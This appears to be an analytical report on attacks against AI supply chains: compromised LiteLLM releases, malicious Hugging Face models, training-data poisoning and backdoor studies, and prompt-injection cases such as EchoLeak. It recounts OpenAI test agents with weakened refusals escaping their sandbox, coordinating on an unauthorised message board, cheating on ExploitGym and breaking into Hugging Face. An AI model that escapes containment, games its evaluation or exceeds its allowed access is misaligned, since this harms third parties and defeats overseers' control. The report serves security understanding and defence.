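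Publishing a release normally required the office laptop, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week so that it could release fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker did so with two stolen accounts. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this would have left more conspicuous records.

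LiteLLM's first explanation, which many news reports repeated, was that the tokens had come from its own gateway's logs, because the coding assistant Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response. Two days later the company replaced this explanation with the one about the master key. Logs can still be a weakness in a gateway. In a separate incident report from March, LiteLLM described a bug that could copy API keys into its logs in plain text.

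Nobody has established a link between the October attacker and TeamPCP, according to Ankura (2026).

### Three minutes to detect, over an hour and a half to remove

The security start-up Aisle says it caught the October package three minutes and 14 seconds after publication, according to Lupa.cz's *Zatímco se řešily chyby v PHP, útočníci propašovali malware*. The company's claim is plausible, since TecnoAndroid reports that several security firms spotted the attack within six minutes.

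Downloads continued after the malicious package was detected. It went up at 11:39 UTC, or 4:39 a.m. in the US Pacific time that LiteLLM used. The company learned of the problem shortly before 13:00, and PyPI stopped distributing the package at about 13:20. The malicious Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. If PyPI had automatically held back a new version as soon as several scanners flagged it, users would have been at risk for only minutes.

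Ondřej Vlček, a founder of Aisle, thought the attackers had taken advantage of a crisis over flaws in the programming language PHP, which was keeping security teams busy. The crisis may have helped them, but LiteLLM's relaxed release rule could equally explain why they published that week.

PyPI recorded about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, according to Wiz figures in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. LiteLLM usually gets about 23 million downloads a week, or around 230,000 in that time, so roughly one in five downloads delivered the malicious version. The rest must have been older versions, perhaps because many users specify the version they want. The 49,000 figure excludes Docker images and is not a count of victims.

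The October malware ran every time someone started Python, even just to check whether they had the malicious version. It looked for the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex, Claude and Cursor, and tried to read the database in which a gateway stores its provider keys. Because the official Docker images were malicious this time, the attack could reach gateways that had been safe in March. Researchers at the security company Socket warned that the code shows the attacker's aims but doesn't prove that the attack worked on any particular gateway.

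The evidence that the attacker used the stolen cloud credentials is firmer. About four and a half hours after the malware sent out its first data, Wiz saw the attacker testing credentials stolen from victims' build pipelines and servers to see whether they gave access to AI models on Amazon's cloud, which is how LLMjacking usually starts. In a few victims' accounts, the attacker went on to list users and access keys, which means these organisations were compromised and not just exposed.

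### How much of this was about AI?

AI was mostly incidental to the March attack. Trend Micro concluded that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and had reached LiteLLM through developers' tools. The Trivy compromise also affected KICS, a code scanner made by the security company Checkmarx, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Most of what the malware collected would be useful to any thief. Google, however, lists TeamPCP among the groups that have begun to target AI software as a way into organisations. Both assessments could be right if the group attacked whatever Trivy gave it access to and found that AI software led to unusually valuable credentials.

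The October attacker was more interested in AI. They searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for model keys, wrote malware that looked for gateway databases and AI tools, and began testing access to models the same day.

Both compromises began with ordinary security failures. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points to the uncancelled key, the unrestricted token and the relaxed release rule, and argues that the October attack needed no AI. I would add only that the token was hidden in a place LiteLLM had created for AI agents, which need permission to change code to be useful. An older kind of automated tool with the same permissions would have been just as dangerous.

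Attackers also compromise AI packages along with many others. In May 2026 researchers at the security company Aikido discovered malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the official library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM says it was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly instead of through that library.

Companies install gateways largely because they use several competing models or want to be able to switch between them. If one provider had most of the market, fewer companies would need a gateway. The market fragmentation that X-Force expected to discourage criminals therefore helped to create this target, and the attackers did not need a dominant AI provider.

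### What would have limited the damage

Some precautions would have worked against only one of the attacks:

| Precaution | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Users install a fixed version they already know | Effective | Effective |
| Users wait a day before installing new versions | Effective | Effective |
| Users check the publisher's signature | Effective only if LiteLLM had been signing its packages | No help, because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the release |
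| Users compare the package with the public source code | Would have revealed the change | Would have revealed the change |
| LiteLLM uses temporary publishing credentials | Would probably have stopped the upload | No help, because the attacker controlled the pipeline |
| LiteLLM cancels leaked keys and limits its tokens | Would not have stopped the Trivy compromise | Would have blocked the attacker's route |

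Waiting before installing new versions looks like the best trade-off for users, because PyPI removed the malicious versions within about three hours in both cases. Security companies scan new packages automatically, so this approach does not depend on other people falling victim first. However, waiting also delays genuine fixes. In April, for example, LiteLLM announced a flaw in the part of its gateway that checks users' keys, and a company that always waits a day would have stayed vulnerable for a day longer. A sensible rule would make exceptions for urgent fixes, though an attacker could then label a malicious version as urgent.

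Companies can also limit what a thief would gain. The permission and spending controls that help against LLMjacking work for gateways too. A build pipeline that only tests a program does not need the credentials for publishing it.

LiteLLM has continued to change its procedures. Since 15 November it has signed releases without a stored signing key that attackers could steal. That alone would not have prevented the October attack, which did not require stealing the key. In November the company also opened a private registry, through which it will distribute fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them. It argues that attackers can use AI agents to turn a public fix into an attack before users have upgraded, but organisations outside the registry will have to wait longer for those fixes.

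## Malicious models and the break-in at Hugging Face

Developers download AI models from Hugging Face much as they download LiteLLM from PyPI, and attackers can spread malware through either site. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face itself.

### Malware in a model file

A model's weights are numbers, but some file formats developers use to save them can also hold instructions. Hugging Face warns in particular about pickle, a common way of saving data in Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and Python follows them when it opens the file. If an attacker adds an instruction that starts a malicious program, the developer runs that program just by loading the model.

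The developer may notice nothing, because the model still works. In a demonstration on the website of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a researcher took a harmless model and added code that read his own cloud credentials. The altered model ran the code and then made the same kind of prediction as before. ModelScan, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, found no issues in the original file and flagged the altered one as critical.

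Newer formats avoid the problem by storing only the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. The best known is Safetensors, which contains no code for the computer to run. But many older models are in other formats and have to be converted. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how the security company HiddenLayer found a way to impersonate the bot that converted models on Hugging Face. An attacker could have used the bot's identity to propose changes to other people's models.

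### A model with altered weights

A model can also do harm when its file contains only numbers. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security showed this with PoisonGPT, an altered version of GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The researchers used a technique for editing single facts to make the model say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. It answered other questions normally, and its accuracy on one standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1%. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

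Such a model contains no malware for a scanner to detect. A user could compare the file with the original, but only after noticing that it came from the wrong publisher.

Criminals can make money much faster with malware than with altered weights. An infected computer yields passwords the same day, but a thief can't profit from a model that makes false claims about the moon landing. A model altered to write code with hidden security holes could be worth a lot, but the attacker would have to wait for the right company to use it and then find the software the model had written.

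### What the scans count

Protect AI scans the public models on Hugging Face. By 1 April 2025, it had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories (project folders). According to its report *4M Models Scanned*, it found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. If each of those models has its own repository, the scanner flagged about 3.7% of repositories.

Protect AI did not say how many of the 51,700 were malicious. Its scanner treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This is sensible for a warning, but it also flags honest developers' models that need custom code. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI had found 3,354 that could run code. The increase since then doesn't measure growth in attacks, because the company scanned far more models the second time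 and had updated its scanner to detect more kinds of problem.

Another security company, JFrog, began scanning the hub in March 2025 and checks what the code in a model does before calling it malicious. JFrog claimed that this removed 96% of the false alarms from the hub's existing scanners. The 96% applies only to false alarms, so it does not mean that the other 4% of flagged models, or about 2,000, are harmful. If 900 out of 1,000 alarms were false, removing 96% of those would leave 36 false alarms and 100 real ones. If 990 were false, it would leave about 40 false alarms and 10 real ones.

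JFrog identified 25 malicious models that the other scanners had missed, according to DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*. This is the closest figure to a confirmed count, but it excludes malicious models that other scanners had already caught, and it comes from a company that sells scanning. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, some models that the hub marks "Dangerous" are harmless, and some malicious models are not marked "Dangerous".

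Security researchers also add to the totals. The sample warning in Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* comes from a demonstration repository named after EICAR, a harmless file used to test antivirus programs. Protect AI pays outside researchers for new ways to attack through model files and received more than 200 reports in about six months. Researchers have to upload an example to test whether the hub's scanners catch a new attack, and the scanners can't detect the uploader's intent.

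### A fake OpenAI release

In May 2026 criminals used Hugging Face to distribute an infostealer. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that imitated Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI release, and copied its description almost word for word. The copied description included an added instruction to run a script, which downloaded the infostealer on Windows computers. The malware stole saved passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

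The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought someone had almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer named no victims, and the number of infected computers could be a small fraction of the downloads.

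HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same script under another account, most of them named after popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. One of the campaign's servers had earlier distributed malware linked to a fake JavaScript package, so the criminals were probably targeting developers in general and using AI mainly as bait. The campaign still counts as a supply-chain attack on AI under the broad reading, because it reached its victims through a model hub, but it is weak evidence that the criminals wanted anything from the models.

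Safetensors could not have helped, because the malware was not in the model. The script fetched its instructions from another website, so the criminals could change the malware without editing the repository.

| Threat | Safetensors | Scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside a model file | Prevents it | Catches known methods, but attackers can disguise the code |
| A malicious script beside the model | No help | May flag the script, but can miss malware it fetches later |
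| Altered weights | No help | No help from a scanner that looks for code |

Hugging Face has added more scanners over time. According to VirusTotal (2025), a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, since October 2025 users have also been able to see its results on Hugging Face before they download a file. In most cases the hub flags a suspicious file but leaves it online, so it is up to users to heed the warning.

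### The break-in of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that intruders had accessed some of the company's internal datasets and several service credentials. They got in with a malicious dataset that ran code when Hugging Face's servers processed it, much as a malicious model file does on a developer's computer. The company found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users run on the hub.

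Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but did not know whose they were. It first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the records of more than 17,000 actions, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own servers.

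Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit software flaws. For the test, OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals. The agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find material that would help them pass. OpenAI's security team received its first alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

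*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the best account of how many agents were involved. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These numbers are approximate because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR said that nothing important was removed without disclosure.

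OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions, whereas METR thought they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly reconciles the two accounts. It reports that most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating but assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. The program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

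The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw involved.

The agents gained far more access than they used. OpenAI said they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and code repositories. But according to a later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets, which appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. They also read some records of customers' searches. OpenAI added that some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset, where other people could have seen it.

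### What a hub compromise could reach

Before the agents broke into the company's servers, they found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, all with permission to change files. A criminal could have used one of these to publish a malicious version of a model under its owner's real name, whereas PoisonGPT depended on a misspelled name that a careful user might notice.

Someone who controlled the hub itself could try this with the most popular models, but a tampered file would reach only people who downloaded it before Hugging Face removed it. As with LiteLLM, companies that kept a known version would be safe, and Safetensors would limit the attacker to changing the weights. Nobody has shown that the agents could have replaced public models, but the access they gained makes it plausible.

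Private material on the hub is also at risk. Companies store unpublished models and datasets there, and applications in Spaces often need keys for other services. Hugging Face detected an earlier intrusion into Spaces in 2024 and suspected that someone had accessed some of these secrets, according to Dataconomy (2024). A thief could sell any keys for paid models to the resellers behind LLMjacking. Nvidia has agreed to buy the hub and will take on these risks.

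### An attack without a criminal or a state

Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The security expert Bruce Schneier still asked why US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the country's main anti-hacking law.

The break-in should not count as a success for IBM's forecast, which concerns criminals who invest in attacks on AI because they expect a profit. No human directed these agents, they were not trying to make money, and OpenAI paid for the computing. But Hugging Face's popularity still mattered. The agents went there because they inferred that it might host ExploitGym's models, datasets and solutions, which was a reasonable guess because most people publish such things there. A dominant platform can therefore attract an attacker who wants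 one particular item and doesn't care how many other people use the platform.

The attack also suggests that skilled labour will become a smaller part of an attacker's costs. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar capabilities soon. OpenAI has an interest in portraying its models as powerful, but Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion from its own records. If OpenAI is right, criminals will be able to attack less common AI products profitably, because they won't need to pay experts to study each one.

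Computing may remain expensive for a while. The agents behind the attack used an exceptionally large amount of it, and METR used roughly $400,000 worth of model access just to investigate them. A criminal paying the normal price might find it cheaper to break in with stolen passwords, but one who had hijacked a company's AI account could leave that company with the bill.

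## Poisoned training data and planted web content

The malicious dataset that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Data poisoning works more slowly, because the attacker plants material that changes what a model learns. Researchers have shown that outsiders could poison models trained on the open web, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a threat actor has done so to a major deployed model.

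### From a web page to a model

Developers get most of their training text from crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open training set. Software then strips out menus and other clutter and discards pages that are repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language, but far too much text remains for people to read.

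An outsider can get text into training data by publishing pages, commenting on other people's pages or editing a site such as Wikipedia. Publishers of image collections often release only a list of web addresses with captions, for reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Whoever owns an address can change the picture before a user downloads it.

A planted page can reach every developer who uses the same web crawl, just as a compromised software library can affect every program that uses it. A small market share therefore does little to protect a model.

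### Expired addresses and timed edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two cheap ways an attacker could do that.

The first method is to buy expired web addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned pictures. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M. The researchers then tested on their own computers how many images an attacker would need to replace. When they replaced 1,000 well-chosen images, the model they trained misidentified the targeted picture in 60% of cases. Finding images with suitable captions made the attack more expensive, but they kept the cost of the addresses under $1,000.

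The researchers also bought some of the expired addresses, returned an error message to anyone who requested a picture, and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads of the collections that an attacker could have poisoned.

The second way is to edit Wikipedia just before somebody copies it. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes on a fixed schedule, and a copy keeps any vandalism that was on the page when it was made. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in a copy of English Wikipedia. For other languages the median was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledged that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker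 well below these figures.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Measuring poison as a percentage makes poisoning look harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

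The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (also called weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a training budget. To separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of text, they also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. Each document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger, so that a model that always wrote badly would not count as a success. They repeated every set-up three times with different random starting points.

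With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and about equally well. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens in total

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

or about one token in 620,000. In the smallest model's text the same documents made up 0.0035%, a share more than 20 times as large. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share, such as 0.1%. For the largest model that would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

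The pattern also held for fine-tuning and for attacks that made a model switch from English to German. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on old claims should worry about a few dozen bad records, even among many thousands. However, the researchers wrote both the questions and the answers in their poisoned examples, whereas somebody who files a false claim controls only part of the record.

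The experiment is limited evidence of danger. A model that produces nonsense when it reads a strange phrase would embarrass its provider but earn a criminal little money. The largest model tested, with 13 billion parameters, was small compared with the leading commercial ones. Developers also train models further to make them helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not establish that a backdoor would survive this. When they simulated such training on models with the language-switching backdoor, it almost entirely removed the backdoor from one model and greatly weakened it in another. But they used training examples that directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not choose such examples.

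### How many pages an attacker would need

The 250 documents are those that reach the model, and an attacker would have to publish many more. Graf and colleagues estimated how many by following comments through the steps that turn web pages into training text. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. Of the comments they inserted into saved copies of those pages, 71.9% survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters:

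3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, or roughly 6,300 if they visited only pages with comment sections. The real numbers would be higher, since some sites require a login and moderators delete spam, but commenting software could still make the attack practical. Advertisements would not work, because the crawler doesn't save their text.

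Some developers use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. The 250-document attack would probably fail against such a developer, but ordinary-looking propaganda might survive the rewriting.

### Do larger models resist poisoning?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models to act as agents that carry out commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the original training text so that a trigger would make the agent run a program of the attacker's choosing. The backdoor survived all the later training, which was clean.

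The most effective trigger was ordinary text that might already be on the target's computer. It worked on 13.1% of test requests in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if any try ran the program, so the success rate on a single try was lower. They argued that this measure was fair because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times.

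Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They planted a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After further training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models roughly ten times its size or larger kept under 15%.

| Study | Largest model | Planted behaviour | Poisoned share | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.00016% (250 documents) | Not tested for this behaviour |
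| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Preference for one company | 0.001–0.1% | Faded more in larger models |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running an attacker's program after a trigger | 0.1% | Survived, and was stronger in larger models |

The behaviours may explain the difference. Ordinary training has more chances to change a preference between two companies, which can affect many answers, than a backdoor, which stays inactive until its trigger appears. The two teams also used different models, training text and later training, which may also have contributed. In the experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to poison also depended on how far training had progressed.

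The 250-document figure does not apply to this more useful attack. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used the equivalent of about 500,000 poisoned documents. When they cut that to 2,500 and used a rare phrase as the trigger, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single run, and in a run with 20 times as much poison the backdoor worked on 0.8%, so neither figure is precise.

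### Defences

The publisher of an image list can include a digital fingerprint of each image so that users can discard any image that no longer matches. Six of the collections that Carlini and colleagues studied now provide these fingerprints. But harmless changes such as resizing also alter the fingerprint. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched, so a strict check would have discarded 1.8 million images, probably almost none of them poisoned.

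Wikipedia could hold each copy of its articles for a day and apply its editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The rest of the web has no editors to make such corrections and no trusted original to check copies against.

Filters have to be extremely good if an attack needs so few documents. If somebody planted 10,000 documents and needed 250, a filter would have to catch more than 97.5% of them. Hu and colleagues wrote most of their poison as ordinary technical prose, which leaves a filter little to detect. They think restricting what a finished agent may do is more practical, for instance by requiring a person's approval for risky commands. Such restrictions work whatever the trigger is, but they can't stop a chatbot from repeating a planted falsehood.

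### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through the open web is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Russian websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes the American Sunlight Project, a research group, which warned in February 2025 that the sites seemed intended to influence chatbots more than human readers, a practice the group called "LLM grooming". The group counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database.

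In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Many people took this as a sign that Russia had poisoned the models.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed that explanation. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the site to support the claim.

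Almost all the citations were in answers to very specific questions about stories that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers attributed these citations to data voids, topics on which a web search finds little reliable material. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim about a laboratory in Armenia may find only Pravda pages, even if its training data contained none of them.

The gap between a third and 5% depends heavily on the questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. When a commentator at the Australian university UTS (2025) tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, both chatbots rejected the claims. But the study by Alyukov and colleagues was also small. It took place on a single day, and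 repeating 13 questions many times gives little evidence of how chatbots would answer others. The study also could not rule out that the chatbots had invented some of the false claims.

I think data voids better explain the citations, since a chatbot that links to a page has usually just looked it up. The network's operators may still be trying to manipulate chatbots. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit and now works for the company Alethea, defines LLM grooming as publishing poor material at scale so that AI systems retrieve it. By that definition, LLM grooming can succeed without affecting training.

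The remedy depends on how the claims reached the model. If they come from search results, a provider can exclude the sites immediately, and a newspaper can fill the gap in coverage with one good article. If the model learned them in training, the provider may have to retrain it. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help distinguish the two cases, because the model would have to rely on its training or make something up.

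### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses have also begun to manipulate assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in emails and found 50 different prompts designed to make an assistant favour a particular company. The prompts came from 31 companies, including a security vendor and businesses in finance, health and law.

The companies hid the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A reader who clicks one expects a summary of the page, but the link also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction in its memory, it may recommend the company weeks later. This affects one user's assistant but does not change the model's training, so it is closer to the hidden instructions that attackers put in emails and documents than to data poisoning.

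Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Users can check and delete what their assistant has stored.

The practice resembles what X-Force expected of criminals, although every company Microsoft identified was a real business. Website owners can add the buttons with a ready-made plug-in, and they don't have to target a single dominant assistant. Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok all accept a prompt inside a link in much the same way, so supporting another one takes almost no extra work.

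### Has anyone poisoned a major model?

There is no confirmed public case of a threat actor poisoning the training data of a major deployed model. The Pravda audits measured chatbots' answers, and Microsoft's cases involved memory. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had bought expired domains to replace the images. The only suspicious match was a speculator showing advertisements. They checked only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million sites where LAION-400M images had changed, and they looked for only one method of poisoning.

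The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no attack has succeeded, because a successful backdoor would be very hard to notice. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never misbehaved without the trigger. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data. If each poisoning had a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, there would be a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that five successful attacks had all gone undiscovered.

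There are better reasons to think criminals have mostly left training data alone. Like someone who alters a model's weights, a poisoner has to wait a long time for any profit, and can't be sure the backdoor will survive the developer's later training. Propagandists may accept the delay and uncertainty because they publish the material for human readers anyway.

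## Assistants and agents turned against their users

Text that an attacker plants where an assistant will read it while working can take effect in seconds, while text planted in training data may take months to affect a model. If the assistant can also open private files, the attacker may be able to steal them. Researchers have shown that this works against leading products, but in the best-known real thefts involving assistants in 2025, the attackers relied on stolen tokens and ordinary malware.

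### Why an assistant can be misdirected

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer asks the company's assistant to summarise a claimant's letter. The assistant's software combines the insurer's standing instructions, the handler's question, the letter and any company documents that seem relevant into one text, and the model responds to the whole text. If the claimant has hidden a sentence in the letter asking for other customers' bank details, the model cannot reliably distinguish that sentence, which it should only summarise, from instructions it should follow.

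Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that language models have no equally strict safeguard, because instructions and documents are both free-form language.

The assistant works on the handler's behalf, so it can open other customers' files that the claimant has no right to open. A prompt injection therefore lets an outsider use an insider's permissions. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker needs four things to steal data this way: a message that reaches the assistant, an assistant with access to private material, a model that follows instructions in what it retrieves, and a route for sending data out. Without that route, the attacker can still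 make the assistant give a wrong answer but can't collect the files.

OWASP, a software-security non-profit, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of threats to language-model applications, according to CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. The ranking is a judgement about risk and does not mean that prompt injection causes the most losses.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's mail and documents. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024.

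The email contained instructions that read like a normal business request. They took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email along with internal material. Copilot then put some of the internal material into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software contacted the address automatically. The employee did not have to click on anything or open the email.

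Three of Microsoft's safeguards should have prevented this. One looked for malicious instructions in incoming text, another removed outside links from answers, and a third limited which websites an answer could contact. The researchers got past all three. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings in June. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers.

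Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Both scores measure what an attacker could do with the flaw, not how often anyone did. The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind. The product was real, but the attack was a controlled test by researchers.

Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how, in February 2024, a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about five months after its discovery, and took about four months to fix EchoLeak. In 2025 OpenAI took up to two months to fix Shadowleak, a similar flaw affecting users who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to Gmail. A criminal who had found any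 of these flaws independently could have used it during those months.

EchoLeak has no known victims, which is better evidence that nobody exploited it than it would be for most flaws, because Microsoft runs Copilot and could search its own records. Customers would have found an attack harder to spot than Microsoft would. With Shadowleak, for example, the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and network might have seen nothing.

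X-Force's reasoning fits EchoLeak better than it fits most attacks on AI so far. The researchers had to defeat safeguards specific to Copilot, and much of that work would not have helped them attack another assistant. A criminal would put in that much effort only if many companies used the product. But Microsoft could fix the vulnerability for every customer at once, so a criminal's work could have become useless in a day.

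### Salesloft Drift

Companies use Drift, an AI chat product owned by Salesloft, to talk to potential buyers on their websites. Customers can connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records, by giving Drift a token that lets it into their Salesforce account without a password.

In August 2025 thieves used stolen Drift tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat analysts estimated that the thefts had potentially affected more than 700 organisations, a figure that includes organisations that were exposed but not necessarily compromised. The thieves copied business contact details and the text of support requests, then searched the copies for passwords and cloud keys that customers had sent to support staff. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which all sell security products, confirmed that they were among the victims.

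Salesforce accepted the thieves' requests because the tokens were genuine, so the thieves did not have to trick a model. The same theft would have worked if Drift had been a calendar program. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) correctly treats the incident as evidence that criminals now harvest the credentials around companies' AI services, but AI mattered here mainly because it gave companies a reason to connect another supplier to their customer records.

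The incident also shows that an AI product doesn't have to dominate its market for an attack on it to do widespread damage. Several hundred customers had connected Drift to something valuable, and the thieves could reach all of them through that one supplier.

### The Nx packages

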